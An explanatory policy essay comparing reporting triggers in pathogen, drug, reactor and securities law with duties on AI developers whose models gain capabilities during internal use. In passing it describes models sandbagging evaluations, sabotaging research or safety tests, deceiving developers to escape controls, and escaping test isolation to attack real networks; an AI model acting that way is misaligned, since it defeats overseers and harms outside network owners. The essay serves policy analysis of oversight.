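# What should oblige a report: pathogen, drug, reactor and securities rules compared with AI capability gains inside a lab

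## What makes a duty to report begin?

A reporting duty is a legal obligation to tell an authority or the public about something that a person or company plans to do, is doing or has found out. A US laboratory that wants to keep anthrax must register with the government. A drug company must file with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before giving a new drug to a volunteer, and a company must usually file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before offering its shares to the public. The reporting trigger is the event or condition that starts the duty, and it differs between fields.

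The trigger for a duty to report is hard to choose for artificial intelligence. A company can train a model, discover that it can do things no earlier model could, and use it on the company's own software without ever offering it to a customer. A duty that begins at sale would never apply to that model, even though it can still cause harm.

Anthropic, a US developer, began using an early version of its model Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026 and announced it six weeks later, on 7 April (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*). Anthropic then gave the model to a small set of cybersecurity partners. It does not plan a general commercial release, because the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers without human help. The gap between first internal use and launch varies. OpenAI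 used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before releasing it. Outside testers had GPT-5 for three weeks before its release, though OpenAI's own staff may have had it for longer. Delaney and colleagues argue that during this gap an employee could misuse the model, someone could steal a copy, or the model could sabotage the research it is helping with.

An explainer that CNA published on 16 September 2026 found no broad US federal requirement for AI developers to disclose dangerous behaviour or alarming new capabilities before concrete harm results. Three states (California, New York and Illinois) have enacted laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), it is still an open question whether the EU's AI Act applies to a model that only its maker uses.

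### What happens to a model inside the laboratory

A modern AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone who copies the file has the model. A training run is the long computing job that sets the weights. Software repeatedly shows the model examples from a broad body of data, measures its errors and adjusts the weights. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) this takes. Several laws use a figure of 10^26, a one followed by 26 zeros.

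After the main training run, developers continue to change the model through post-training. This includes fine-tuning, which is further training on narrower material, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software strengthens the behavior that succeeded. Developers also use post-training to teach the model to refuse harmful requests, but they often keep "helpful-only" versions without those refusals for their own research.

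Each of these stages can produce a capability gain, an increase in what the model can do. Giving a system more access or new connections can also produce one, without any training or change to the model's weights. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, list some of what a company may give an internal system but would never give a customer's chatbot: access to the company's private code, the power to launch training runs, and links to other AI systems.

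A developer or an outsider runs a capability evaluation to find out what a model can do. Some evaluations are sets of software problems, and others are experiments with people. Anthropic, for example, tested whether a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview helped participants write virology protocols, comparing them with participants who had an older model or no AI. Many developers set capability thresholds, which are stated levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must do something. The date of an evaluation shows only when an ability was discovered, and the model may have had it for weeks. The model may also sandbag, or deliberately underperform, which hides what it can do.

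Internal deployment is the developer's use of a model for its own work, before release or without it. Kwon and Casper separate this from development, when a tool exists but does no real work yet. The line is clear enough on paper. In practice a few researchers try the model, then a team relies on it, then it has permissions across the company, and no single day stands out as the day of deployment. Developers increasingly use such models to automate AI research itself, with limited outside oversight, as Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) note in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*

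### The parts of a reporting duty

Any reporting duty has to settle whom it covers, what event starts it and, though people tend to skip this, who judges that the event has occurred. Sometimes that takes almost no judgment. Under *Registration and related security risk assessments* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, nobody may possess, use or transfer a select agent without a certificate unless an exemption applies. Select agents are the pathogens and toxins on official US lists, so a laboratory has to know what it holds but does not have to judge whether it is dangerous. Under securities law, by contrast, a public company decides for itself whether a cybersecurity incident is material, meaning substantially likely to matter to a reasonable investor's decision, and must disclose a material incident within four business days of that decision.

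AI rules lean towards the second approach. The EU's Code of Practice, a guide that developers can sign to show compliance with the AI Act, calls for a company to re-examine its earlier safety case when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined it. Kwon and Casper object that a company could retrain a model slightly every day in February, call each change immaterial, and have a substantially different system by March without reporting it.

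Reporting duties also differ in timing and recipient. A report can come before the act, when an authority can still prevent it, or afterwards, when the authority can only respond. One law may name several recipients. Under California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced models whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), some reports go to the public through the developer's website and others go in confidence to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

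The last part is what follows from the report. Some rules require only notice, so the company can report and carry on, while others make it wait for permission, as a laboratory does for its select agent certificate. Drug law falls between the two. The filing for a first human trial is called an investigational new drug application, or IND, but the definitions in eCFR's *Investigational New Drug Application* treat it as another name for a "notice". The sponsor (the company or person responsible for the trial) files, waits 30 days and may then begin, unless the FDA orders a clinical hold. To keep a trial from starting, reviewers must act within those 30 days, and in *New Drug Antibiotic and Biologic Drug Product Regulations Part 3* the FDA concedes that the process gives them little time to decide.

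The other two regimes in the table cover nuclear construction (eCFR's *License required; limited work authorization*) and the sale of securities (govinfo's *Prohibitions relating to interstate commerce and the mails*, which reproduces section 5 of the Securities Act).

| Trigger | Whom it covers | Event that starts the duty | Who judges that it has occurred | Before or after | Who receives the report | What follows |
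|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possession | Any person or organisation without an exemption | Holding, using or transferring a select agent | The holder, against an official list | Before | Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, or the Agriculture Department's inspection service | Permission: a certificate, valid for three years at most |
| First human dose | The sponsor of a trial | A plan to test an unapproved drug in people | The sponsor | Before | FDA | Notice with a 30-day wait; the FDA can order a hold |
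| Construction | Anyone building a reactor | Starting work on safety-related and certain other parts | The builder, against a list of activities | Before | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Permission: a construction permit or an equivalent |
| Sale | Anyone offering a security without an exemption | An offer, then a sale | The seller | Before | SEC, and buyers through the prospectus | No offer until the seller has filed; no sale until the filing is in effect |
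| Material event | Public companies | The company's finding that a cyber incident is material | The company | After, within four business days | Investors | Notice only |

In the first four rows, the duty attaches to a deliberate act. A company knows when it is about to dose a volunteer or pour a foundation, so the law can require a report first. A capability gain is a result, and often a surprising one. A developer cannot promise to report 30 days before its model becomes good at breaking into computers, because it may not know that this will happen. For early warning, the duty therefore has to attach to an act that comes before the gain or soon after it, such as starting a training run or using the model internally. The alternative is to attach the duty to discovery, as the material-event rule does, in which case the report comes after the gain.

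### Scope conditions and triggers

California's SB 53 uses a threshold common in AI law, 10^26 training operations, to determine whom the law covers rather than when they must report. The law applies to frontier developers, defined as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a broad general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. A developer counts as "large" and has extra duties if it and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

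The developer must publish a transparency report before or when it makes a new or substantially modified model available to a third party. It must tell the Office of Emergency Services about any critical safety incident, the statute's term for a short list of serious events, within 15 days of discovering it. A large developer must also send that office a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it proposes.

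A hypothetical case shows that a model can come under California's law and gain a new ability without triggering a report. A company with $2 billion in revenue trains its first big model with 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the threshold. In February it spends another 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. California counts post-training, so the total is now 1.1 × 10^26 and the law covers the model. Suppose the February work also made the model far better at attacking computer networks, and the company's engineers use it every day from March. Neither crossing the threshold, the new ability nor the daily use triggers a report. The company doesn't have to publish a transparency report because no third party has the model. There is no incident to report because nobody has been harmed and the model has not deceived the company to escape its controls. The company does have to publish a general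 framework that describes, among other things, how it reviews risks when it decides to use a model "extensively internally", but the statute does not define "extensively". The company would tell the state about this particular model in its next periodic summary, if it had assessed the model by then.

A legislature could use the same number to require a report whenever a training run passes 10^26. New York has a more limited rule, under which large developers must file a statement with the state before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model, and must renew the statement every two years. Kwon and Casper point out that this gives the state a list of companies but doesn't tell it which systems they run internally or how capable those systems are. They also describe a circular problem in laws without such a register. A regulator needs to know a company's training compute to establish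 that the law covers the company, but can't demand that figure until it has established this.

California's legislature seems to have anticipated some of this. AGORA's text has the state's Department of Technology recommend updates to the definitions every year and consider how early a company can tell that the law covers it, how simple the determination is, and whether anyone other than the developer can verify it. These requirements are sensible, but they address only the scope condition, and a trigger needs its own tests.

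### Six tests for a trigger

1. Can the firm date the event? A clinic writes down the day of the first dose, while a model that drifts from experiment into everyday use has no such day.
2. Does it track the danger? Training compute stays at the same figure when a developer connects its model to powerful new tools.
3. Does it come before harm? In California the theft of a model's weights becomes a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury.
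4. Is it hard to avoid? A developer can put off a duty that begins at release for as long as it keeps the model to itself.
5. Can an outsider check it? An inspector can see a reactor's foundations from the edge of the site, but nobody outside an AI company can see an engineer give a model new permissions.
6. Does it produce few reports that do not matter? The reactor rule leaves out fences, site clearing and excavation, whereas a duty to report every round of fine-tuning could mean a report every day.

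The third test has already had a downside in practice. According to a California Assembly analysis, amendments to SB 53 narrowed certain categories of critical safety incident to those that result in harm. The state presumably receives fewer reports about near misses as a result, which is a gain on the sixth test, but in those categories the first report arrives only after someone is hurt.

Other trade-offs are likely to be as difficult. A developer can get training compute from its own records, but that figure is only loosely related to what the model can do. An evaluation result measures the danger much more directly, but the developer usually chooses the test and when to run it. Failing the fourth test may be more serious than it appears, because a trigger that companies can avoid may change what they do. Delaney and colleagues already expect developers to become reluctant to release models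 that speed up AI research, since a release would help their competitors. A duty that begins at release would give them another reason to keep such a model internal.

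## Is it enough to require a report when something is sold?

A sale is easy to date, and the seller knows about it in advance. Congress tied reporting duties to the sale of securities in 1933 and of drugs in 1938. Most AI law uses a similar trigger, release to outsiders. Such a trigger is enough if little can go wrong before the product reaches a customer. That is true of company shares and mostly true of drugs, but it is disputed for AI models.

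### The sale trigger for drugs and securities

In the autumn of 1937, the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee sold a liquid medicine containing diethylene glycol, a poison that its chemist had used to dissolve the active ingredient. The company had checked the mixture's taste, look and smell but not its toxicity, and no law required it to. More than 100 people died. The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required companies to file an application with the FDA before marketing a new drug.

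At first the application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Since amendments in 1962, a company has had to wait for the agency's approval and show that the drug is effective as well as safe. The new drug application contains the trial results, the drug's composition, the method of manufacture and the proposed label. Section 505 of the Act forbids shipping an unapproved drug across state lines, whether or not anyone pays for it. That would also stop supplies for clinical trials, so Congress exempted them under certain conditions, and the separate filing before the first human dose is based on this exemption.

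The Securities Act of 1933 divides a public offering into stages. Section 5 usually requires a company to file a registration statement before making an offer, describing its business, finances, managers and risks. The company may then make offers and circulate a preliminary prospectus, but it cannot complete sales until the statement takes effect. By default this happens 20 days after filing, but in practice companies delay it until the SEC's staff have finished commenting. The SEC checks whether the disclosure is complete, not whether the shares are a good investment, so a company with very poor prospects can sell shares to the public if it describes itself accurately.

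Many sales need no registration. Ordinary investors can resell their shares without registering them because section 4 applies the duty only to issuers, underwriters and dealers. It also exempts an issuer that makes no public offering. In *SEC v. Ralston Purina* (1953), the Supreme Court tied that exemption to whether the buyers can fend for themselves, which depends largely on their access to the information registration would provide. Under one of the SEC's rules for private offerings, a company can raise any amount from accredited investors, mostly institutions and wealthy people, but must file a short notice within 15 days of the first sale. Other exemptions cover government securities, offerings within a single state, and small offerings.

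In its *Concept Release on Harmonization of Securities Offering Exemptions* (2019), the SEC estimated that issuers raised $2.9 trillion in 2018 through offerings exempt from registration and $1.4 trillion through registered ones. In 1964, Congress added a registration trigger that does not depend on a sale by the company, because some companies had acquired thousands of shareholders without ever registering an offering. Today a company with more than $10 million in assets must register a class of shares once 2,000 people hold it, or 500 who are not accredited investors.

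Drug and securities rules mainly address harm from transactions. The seller knows more about the drug or share than the patient or investor does, and the report is meant to correct this before they commit themselves. Unsold drugs and unissued shares are of little concern because they harm no one. An AI model, however, can harm people who are not its customers.

### Release reports in California, New York and Illinois

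New York and Illinois have adopted California's transparency report, which is due by the time a developer "deploys" a new or substantially modified frontier model. Deploying means giving a third party access to the model, whether or not they pay for it. Access does not count if its primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model, and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) also excludes access primarily for research.

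Suppose a developer lends an unreleased model to ten computer security firms. The developer owes no report if the firms are looking for weaknesses in the model, but must report by the first day of access if they use it to find flaws in their clients' software. Some firms will do both, and then the developer has to decide which purpose is primary. None of the three statutes defines "third party", so it is also unclear whether a sister company would count as one.

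The required contents are modest. Any frontier developer must give its website, a means of contact, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and describe the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its safety framework. It can put this in a system card, the technical document that many developers already publish with a new model.

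California, New York and Illinois tie the public report to deployment, even though their legislatures recognised that a stored or privately used model could cause a catastrophe. AGORA's copy of the California law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, certain crimes or cyberattacks committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. New York and Illinois use the same definition.

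New York nearly chose a different trigger. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the original text of what became the RAISE Act, defined "deploy" as "to use a frontier model" or to make it available to others. A developer's own use would have counted, with exceptions for training, developing and evaluating the model. Before that use began, a large developer would have had to write a safety protocol, publish a redacted version and send that version to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division. The exception for evaluation extends to "other frontier models", but the one for training and development does not, so on a literal reading, a developer that used one model to write the code for its successor would have been deploying the first.

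The governor signed that text on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes to it, and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses California's definition, under which only access by a third party counts. It also drops a provision on distilled models, which are smaller models trained on the outputs of a larger one. The original would have covered a distilled model that cost more than $5 million in computing, even below 10^26 operations. The amendment also replaced the computing-based test for large developers with a test of $500 million in annual revenue, and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

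The amended Act still covers some models that nobody outside the company can use. It applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating" wholly or partly in New York. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes it more narrowly, as applying to developers who make their models available in the state. A model that engineers run only in a Manhattan office is covered, but no transparency report is due until a third party gets access.

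Illinois followed, by votes of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Its main addition is a yearly audit of large developers by an independent third party, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) identifies as the first such requirement in the United States. An earlier version of California's bill would have required audits from 2030, according to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025).

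The Illinois Act's clause on transparency reports has no start date of its own, so it should apply from 1 January 2027, when the Act takes effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists the reports among duties that begin on 1 January 2028, but the Act attaches that date to the safety framework and the audit. During 2027, a large developer would therefore have to summarise assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not yet require, though most will have one anyway because California already requires it.

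Illinois also copied the disclosure statement that New York requires of large developers before release, and in either state a developer can owe $1,000 for each day without one. The statutes specify only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people, but both let the agency in charge ask for more, and New York's regulator may also consider further reporting rules. An official could perhaps use those powers to ask about unreleased models. Otherwise, the main source of information on such models is the periodic summary of internal-use risk that large developers must submit in all three states.

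### Placing a model on the European market

Under the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, most duties for general-purpose models begin when a provider places a model on the market. This means first supplying it for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether for payment or free. Until then, article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development, except testing in real-world conditions.

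The Act covers models trained with much less compute than the American laws require. Guidelines from the European Commission count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the American figure, and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries systemic risk. Its provider must then assess and reduce those risks, and must separately notify the Commission that the model has met the condition for systemic risk.

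The Commission adopted the guidelines on 18 July 2025, two weeks before the duties began to apply (DLA Piper, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025). They are not binding, but Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* notes that the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

| Law | Whom it covers | When the release report is due | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
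| California SB 53 | Developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations; extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Before or when a third party gets access | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | The same thresholds; a link to New York; academic research at the state's accredited universities exempt | The same | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same thresholds | The same | From 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
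| EU AI Act | Providers placing general-purpose models on the EU market; extra duties for systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | By market placement, for signatories of the Code of Practice whose models carry systemic risk | Duties since 2 August 2025; enforcement since 2 August 2026; models already on the market by August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 |

Whether the Act covers a purely internal model depends on what counts as placing it on the market or putting it into service. In the ordinary sense, a company that supplies a model to nobody has not placed it on the market. However, the Act also applies when a company puts an AI system into service, which is defined to include supply for the company's own use. But that definition covers systems, meaning a model together with the software around it, and the duties on general-purpose models are separate.

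Recital 97, part of the explanatory preamble, exempts a provider's own model from the duties if the provider uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for third parties, and if the use does not affect people's rights. These conditions suggest that the duties cover some other internal uses. For example, if a company's unreleased model writes most of the code for its public chatbot, that use might be essential to a service. The company could reply that a recital cannot create a duty that the articles lack, and that a model running only in San Francisco is not on the European market. Both readings seem defensible, so a regulator could hardly rely on these duties to learn of an internal model.

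The Code of Practice calls for a more substantial document than the American transparency reports. Signatories prepare a safety and security model report that describes the model, its systemic risks as they assess them, the measures they took and why they judge the remaining risk acceptable. They give it to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these models, by the time they place the model on the market. Signatories acting in good faith can submit an interim version and complete it within 15 business days. The Code also asks for lighter evaluations at chosen points earlier in a model's life. The company therefore does much of the work before release, but the AI Office gets the full account only when the model goes on the market.

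### Reasons to leave the trigger at release

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give the best general reason to think a report at sale is enough in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between advances in AI methods, the products companies build with them, and the spread of those products through the economy. They argue that benefits and harms come mostly with the spread, which takes years or decades because people have to learn new habits, organisations have to rearrange their work, and firms adopt slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Factory owners, for example, had electric motors for decades before they gained much from them, because they first had to redesign their factories.

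The essay is about AI policy in general, not reporting triggers, but its argument supports requiring a report at release. If harm grows with use, a new ability still inside a laboratory has harmed few people, and an authority that reads about it on release day still has time to respond. An earlier report would also be less informative, because a developer can measure how well a model answers medical questions but not how a hospital will rely on the answers. Narayanan and Kapoor would put many defences near the point of use for similar reasons. For example, an email provider can detect that a message is going to a million strangers, but the model that drafted it doesn't have that information.

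A release trigger is also easy to comply with. Developers train many experimental versions and discard most of them. The trigger applies only to those a company thinks good enough to give to others, when it is probably writing a system card anyway. California's legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. Illinois goes further and lets a developer meet its duties through equivalent federal rules, if any come to exist and the state designates them. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes this mechanism. AEI calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. That supports choosing disclosure over detailed rules, but it does not settle when developers should disclose.

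Reporting before release could also expose trade secrets. A rival cannot test the product yet, so merely learning that a certain method produced a certain ability may be very valuable to it. All three states let developers redact trade secrets from published documents if they describe and justify what they removed and keep the full version for five years.

Secrecy is a better argument against early public reports than against early confidential ones. The states' summaries of internal-use risk go to officials in confidence and are exempt from public-records laws. The SEC also reviews draft registration statements privately before companies make them public. An agency could still leak the reports or have them stolen, and a file on every laboratory's unreleased models would attract spies. Those risks are reasons to keep the reports short and well secured, but they have little bearing on when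 the reports should be due.

### What can go wrong before release

The slow-diffusion argument depends on obstacles to adoption, and a laboratory faces very few when it adopts its own model. A hospital has procurement rules, old software and staff who need training, whereas the laboratory's staff built the model and benefit from using it at once. If it helps them build a better successor, the laboratory's abilities may advance by a generation before any report on the first model is due.

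Narayanan and Kapoor partly answer this. They expect progress to remain limited by what developers can learn from real use, and the successor would have to spread through the economy like any other product. Their answer is weaker against hidden defects. A model that writes its successor's training code or grades its safety tests could introduce errors or deliberate sabotage that people fail to notice. The release report on the successor would then rely on those same tests. This reply assumes that internal models do consequential research work and that human checks miss some of the defects they introduce.

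The harm from theft does not depend on diffusion. A spy agency or criminal group that copies the weights needs no customers and no change in how an industry works, only enough skill and computing power to run the model. The state laws address this danger by requiring a large developer's framework to describe how it secures "unreleased model weights", but they do not require the developer to report what those weights can do when it begins to store them. It is plausible that attackers are also slow to exploit new tools and that other people can use similar models to repair flaws first, which would support a release trigger. But the people making the repairs would need to know what to prepare for, and a release trigger does not require the developer to tell them before release.

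Testing can also harm outsiders. To find out whether a model can break into computers, a developer has to let it try, normally on isolated machines. If the isolation fails, the model may attack a real network whose owner never agreed to take part, as happened several times in 2026. Drug law faces a similar problem, because a company learns what a drug does to people by giving it to some of them. Lawmakers protected those volunteers separately instead of relying on the marketing application. The EU's exception for real-world testing suggests that its legislators recognized that testing can cause harm, though they may have had planned field trials in mind, not accidental escapes.

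Slow diffusion is therefore not enough to justify requiring reports only at release. That policy must also assume that a model outsiders cannot use is very unlikely to do them serious harm. This is reasonable for fraud, bad medical advice and lost jobs, because the damage depends on how many people use the model. It is much harder to defend for theft or a failed test, where one copy or one mistake may be enough to cause serious harm.

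Those who want an earlier trigger have to defend two premises. The first is that at least one route to serious harm before release is likely enough to justify the burden of reporting. The second is that officials could act on the report. For example, an official who learns in March that an unreleased model can break into networks might inspect the developer's security or warn the operators of vulnerable systems. If nobody has the staff or the authority to do such things, reporting earlier mainly means that the government has a record sooner. If both premises hold, a legislature could keep the release report for the public and also require a shorter, confidential report to the government at some earlier event.

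## Why must a laboratory report that it holds a pathogen, and could holding a capable model be treated the same way?

American law on dangerous pathogens once had the same gap that release-based AI laws have today. In 1996 Congress told the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to regulate transfers of select agents, and the department did so through CDC's *Additional Requirements for Facilities Transferring or Receiving Select Agents* (1996). The rules took effect in April 1997 and covered laboratories that sent or received an agent, so a laboratory that already had anthrax and never shipped any did not have to report it.

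In the autumn of 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to news organisations and two senators, and five people died. The FBI later concluded that the spores came from a US Army laboratory, though a National Academies panel found that the science alone could not settle their origin. Congress passed a new law in 2002, and HHS's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2002) put it into effect, citing the anthrax attacks and extending the rules from transfers to "possession and use". A thief or a disloyal employee can take an agent from a laboratory that never ships anything. They can also take the weights of an AI model that has never been released, which is the main reason to consider making possession of a model a trigger for reporting.

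### What a laboratory does before it holds an agent

The regime starts from lists of agents and toxins. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Select Agents and Toxins* (2005), as it stood in August 2026, includes 36 that threaten people and eight more that threaten both people and animals. The Agriculture Department keeps further lists for animals and plants. The lists also cover genetically modified versions of these agents, and any DNA or RNA that can produce an infectious form of a listed virus.

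In choosing what to list, HHS had to consider how badly an agent harms people, how it spreads, and whether treatments or vaccines exist. It left out yellow fever virus because there was an effective vaccine, and camelpox because nobody had linked it to human illness. Its draft covered "full-length" genetic material from listed viruses, but commenters pointed out that someone could delete a single unit and escape the rule with something just as harmful. HHS changed the test to whether the material could yield a virus that infects or replicates. The pathogen list therefore depends on what the material can do only in borderline cases, while a list of AI capabilities would depend on what a model can do for every entry.

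A laboratory that wants a listed agent applies for registration, describing its facilities, the agents, the planned work and the people who will have access. It appoints a Responsible Official with the authority to make sure the laboratory follows the rules, and the FBI checks that official and everyone who will have access to the agents. Under the registration rule in the eCFR, the certificate covers one physical location, specific agents and specific activities. The laboratory must apply for and receive approval before changing any of these.

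The Federal Select Agent Program, which CDC and the Agriculture Department run together, approved 960 such amendments in 2024 after review. More than half changed the description of already approved work. New applicants can wait much longer. Of the 15 new applications the program considered that year, two dated from 2019; it approved one, and the applicant withdrew the other. A company that alters its models every week could hardly work under a permit like this, so an AI version would probably have to require notice of changes without making the company wait for approval.

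Toxins have quantity limits because a tiny amount may be useful for research and too small to threaten the public. The current limits include 1 milligram of botulinum neurotoxins and 1,000 milligrams of ricin, counted across everything one lead researcher controls. Below the limit, a researcher does not have to register but must check who receives any toxin and why, and must report suspicious activity. In 2002, one commenter proposed a botulinum limit of 13 milligrams. HHS refused, saying that even the smaller amounts it had specified could kill a significant number of people.

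Anyone can also ask the government to exclude a weakened strain from the rules if it no longer poses a severe threat, and the program publishes each exclusion so that other laboratories can use the strain too. A sample loses the exclusion if someone manipulates it in a way that restores or enhances its virulence. The nearest AI counterpart is a model trained to refuse dangerous requests, since further training can remove the refusals. However, the holder of a weakened strain has to persuade an agency that it is safe, while an AI developer mostly judges its own safeguards.

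### Finding an agent by surprise

Registration rules are written for laboratories that choose to hold an agent, but a hospital laboratory may find one while testing a sick patient's blood. The Code of Federal Regulations therefore exempts the laboratory from registration for that sample if it reports the agent, keeps the sample secure, and destroys or transfers it within seven days, or 30 days for botulinum neurotoxin and certain staphylococcal toxins. It must report the most dangerous agents immediately by telephone, fax or email, and file a form within seven days for any agent. To keep the sample, it must register.

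The duty to report a newly discovered pathogen is the part of pathogen law most like a duty to report a capability gain. The laboratory could not have reported the pathogen in advance, so the deadline runs from the discovery. The Federal Select Agent Program received 1,484 reports of this kind in 2024. That number depends on which pathogens are listed. Three species of *Brucella*, bacteria that people can catch from livestock, accounted for 240 of the reports. HHS proposed taking those species off the list in the Federal Register (2024), and they are no longer on it.

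A reporting duty that starts at identification starts late, because people have already been handling the agent for some time. The Federal Select Agent Program received 273 reports of releases in 2024. A release usually means a worker was exposed, and only rarely that anything left the building. Unregistered organisations sent 190 of those reports and accounted for 876 of the 945 people who received precautionary care, such as monitoring or antibiotics. One cause the program lists is work on an open bench with samples that staff later identified as select agents. People who know they are handling plague take precautions they would skip for an ordinary culture. Engineers who use a new model for three weeks before anyone tests it for dangerous abilities are in much the same position as staff handling a sample not yet identified.

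### Thefts, losses and forgotten vials

Anyone who discovers the theft or loss of a select agent must notify the authorities immediately, even if the agent later turns up. The same deadline applies when a release exposes a worker or gets past the primary barriers around the agent. Both duties apply even if nobody is hurt, unlike California's rule on stolen model weights.

The program's latest annual report, for 2024, lists 230 registered organisations, nine losses and no thefts. Eight of the losses were record-keeping problems, such as a vial that someone used or destroyed without updating the inventory. None of the 273 reported releases made anyone ill. Most of the reports therefore concerned harmless events, which would be an argument against the trigger if reports took a lot of work to handle. With 230 registrants, the government can investigate each loss, and it referred all nine to the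 FBI.

Possession rules also depend on people knowing what they possess. Learn Laws, a training company, summarizes a notice of 8 September 2026 in *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting* (2026). According to the summary, officials know of at least 100 cases since 2003 in which someone discovered a select agent at a facility that was not registered to hold it. Some samples belonged to researchers who had left, and others were labeled with obsolete names. CDC now proposes an explicit duty to report such discoveries immediately, with a dedicated form, and is taking comments until 9 November. AI companies save many intermediate versions of a model during training, and some companies could plausibly have similar trouble keeping track of them.

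### A register of capable models

A legislature could copy most of this structure. It would publish a list of capabilities, with a threshold for each. A developer that held the weights of a model above a threshold would notify an agency within seven days of finding out that the model was above it. The notice would name a responsible official and state what the model can do, where the developer stores the weights and who can use them. The developer would keep this information up to date and report any theft or unexplained copying immediately.

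The advantage of this trigger is that the duty to report applies whether the company sells the model, runs it only for its own engineers or leaves it on a disk, so nobody has to determine when internal deployment began. A capability threshold also follows the danger more closely than a training compute threshold does.

The hard part is listing the capabilities that would trigger a report, and developers have already drafted such lists for their own use. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework sets two levels, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model is High in biology if it meaningfully helps a novice create a known threat, and Critical if, for example, it enables an expert to create a highly dangerous new one. In cybersecurity, High includes automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, while Critical includes finding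 and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help. In September 2026, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model in cybersecurity.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds critical capability levels. A model reaches the level for weapons if it helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. The framework also has a level for harmful manipulation, which OpenAI's framework does not track. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, rewritten in February 2026, distinguishes between helping people with basic technical training with known chemical and biological weapons and helping with novel ones. It also has a threshold for sabotage, which depends partly on how much people rely on the model and what it can access.

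These documents cover the same main subjects but use different measures. OpenAI compares a model's help in biology with what people could do using the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's level requires an estimate of expected harm, which depends on how many people would try to cause it. One model could easily be above the threshold at one company and below it at another. The definitions differ more for AI research. OpenAI's High level is a model that helps each of the company's researchers as much as a capable mid-career engineer would, whereas Google DeepMind looks for AI progress well above its historical rate.

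A law could not simply refer to each developer's own thresholds, because a developer could then change its legal duties by editing its policy. But the developers' frameworks give some support to a reporting duty triggered by possession, because both OpenAI and Google DeepMind accept that holding some models calls for precautions. OpenAI requires safeguards at its Critical level during development as well as before release, and Google DeepMind ties the security of model weights to its capability levels.

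### The AI Incident Reporting Act

A federal bill comes close to this idea. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 25 June 2026 (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026). It is listed as H.R. 9477, before the House Committee on Energy and Commerce (LegiScan, *Bill Texts*, 2026). The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would give the Secretary of Commerce 180 days after enactment to set "capability or other thresholds" and designate the models and developers it covers. A covered developer would then have seven days to report once it "knows, or reasonably believes" that reportable activity has occurred.

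The bill does not define a dangerous capability. It lists kinds of reportable activity, and three of them describe what a model can do:

- It could materially enable or speed up cyberattacks on important software or infrastructure, at a scale, speed or level of sophistication that could seriously threaten national security or public safety.
- It could help people develop, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons when they would otherwise lack the ability, with similar potential consequences.
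- It has shown, "when unprompted", that it can materially accelerate or automate AI research, and the developer knows or reasonably believes that this could have serious implications.

The other entries cover attempts by a model to escape human control, theft of weights, and near misses in which only luck prevented harm. The Secretary could add more by rule.

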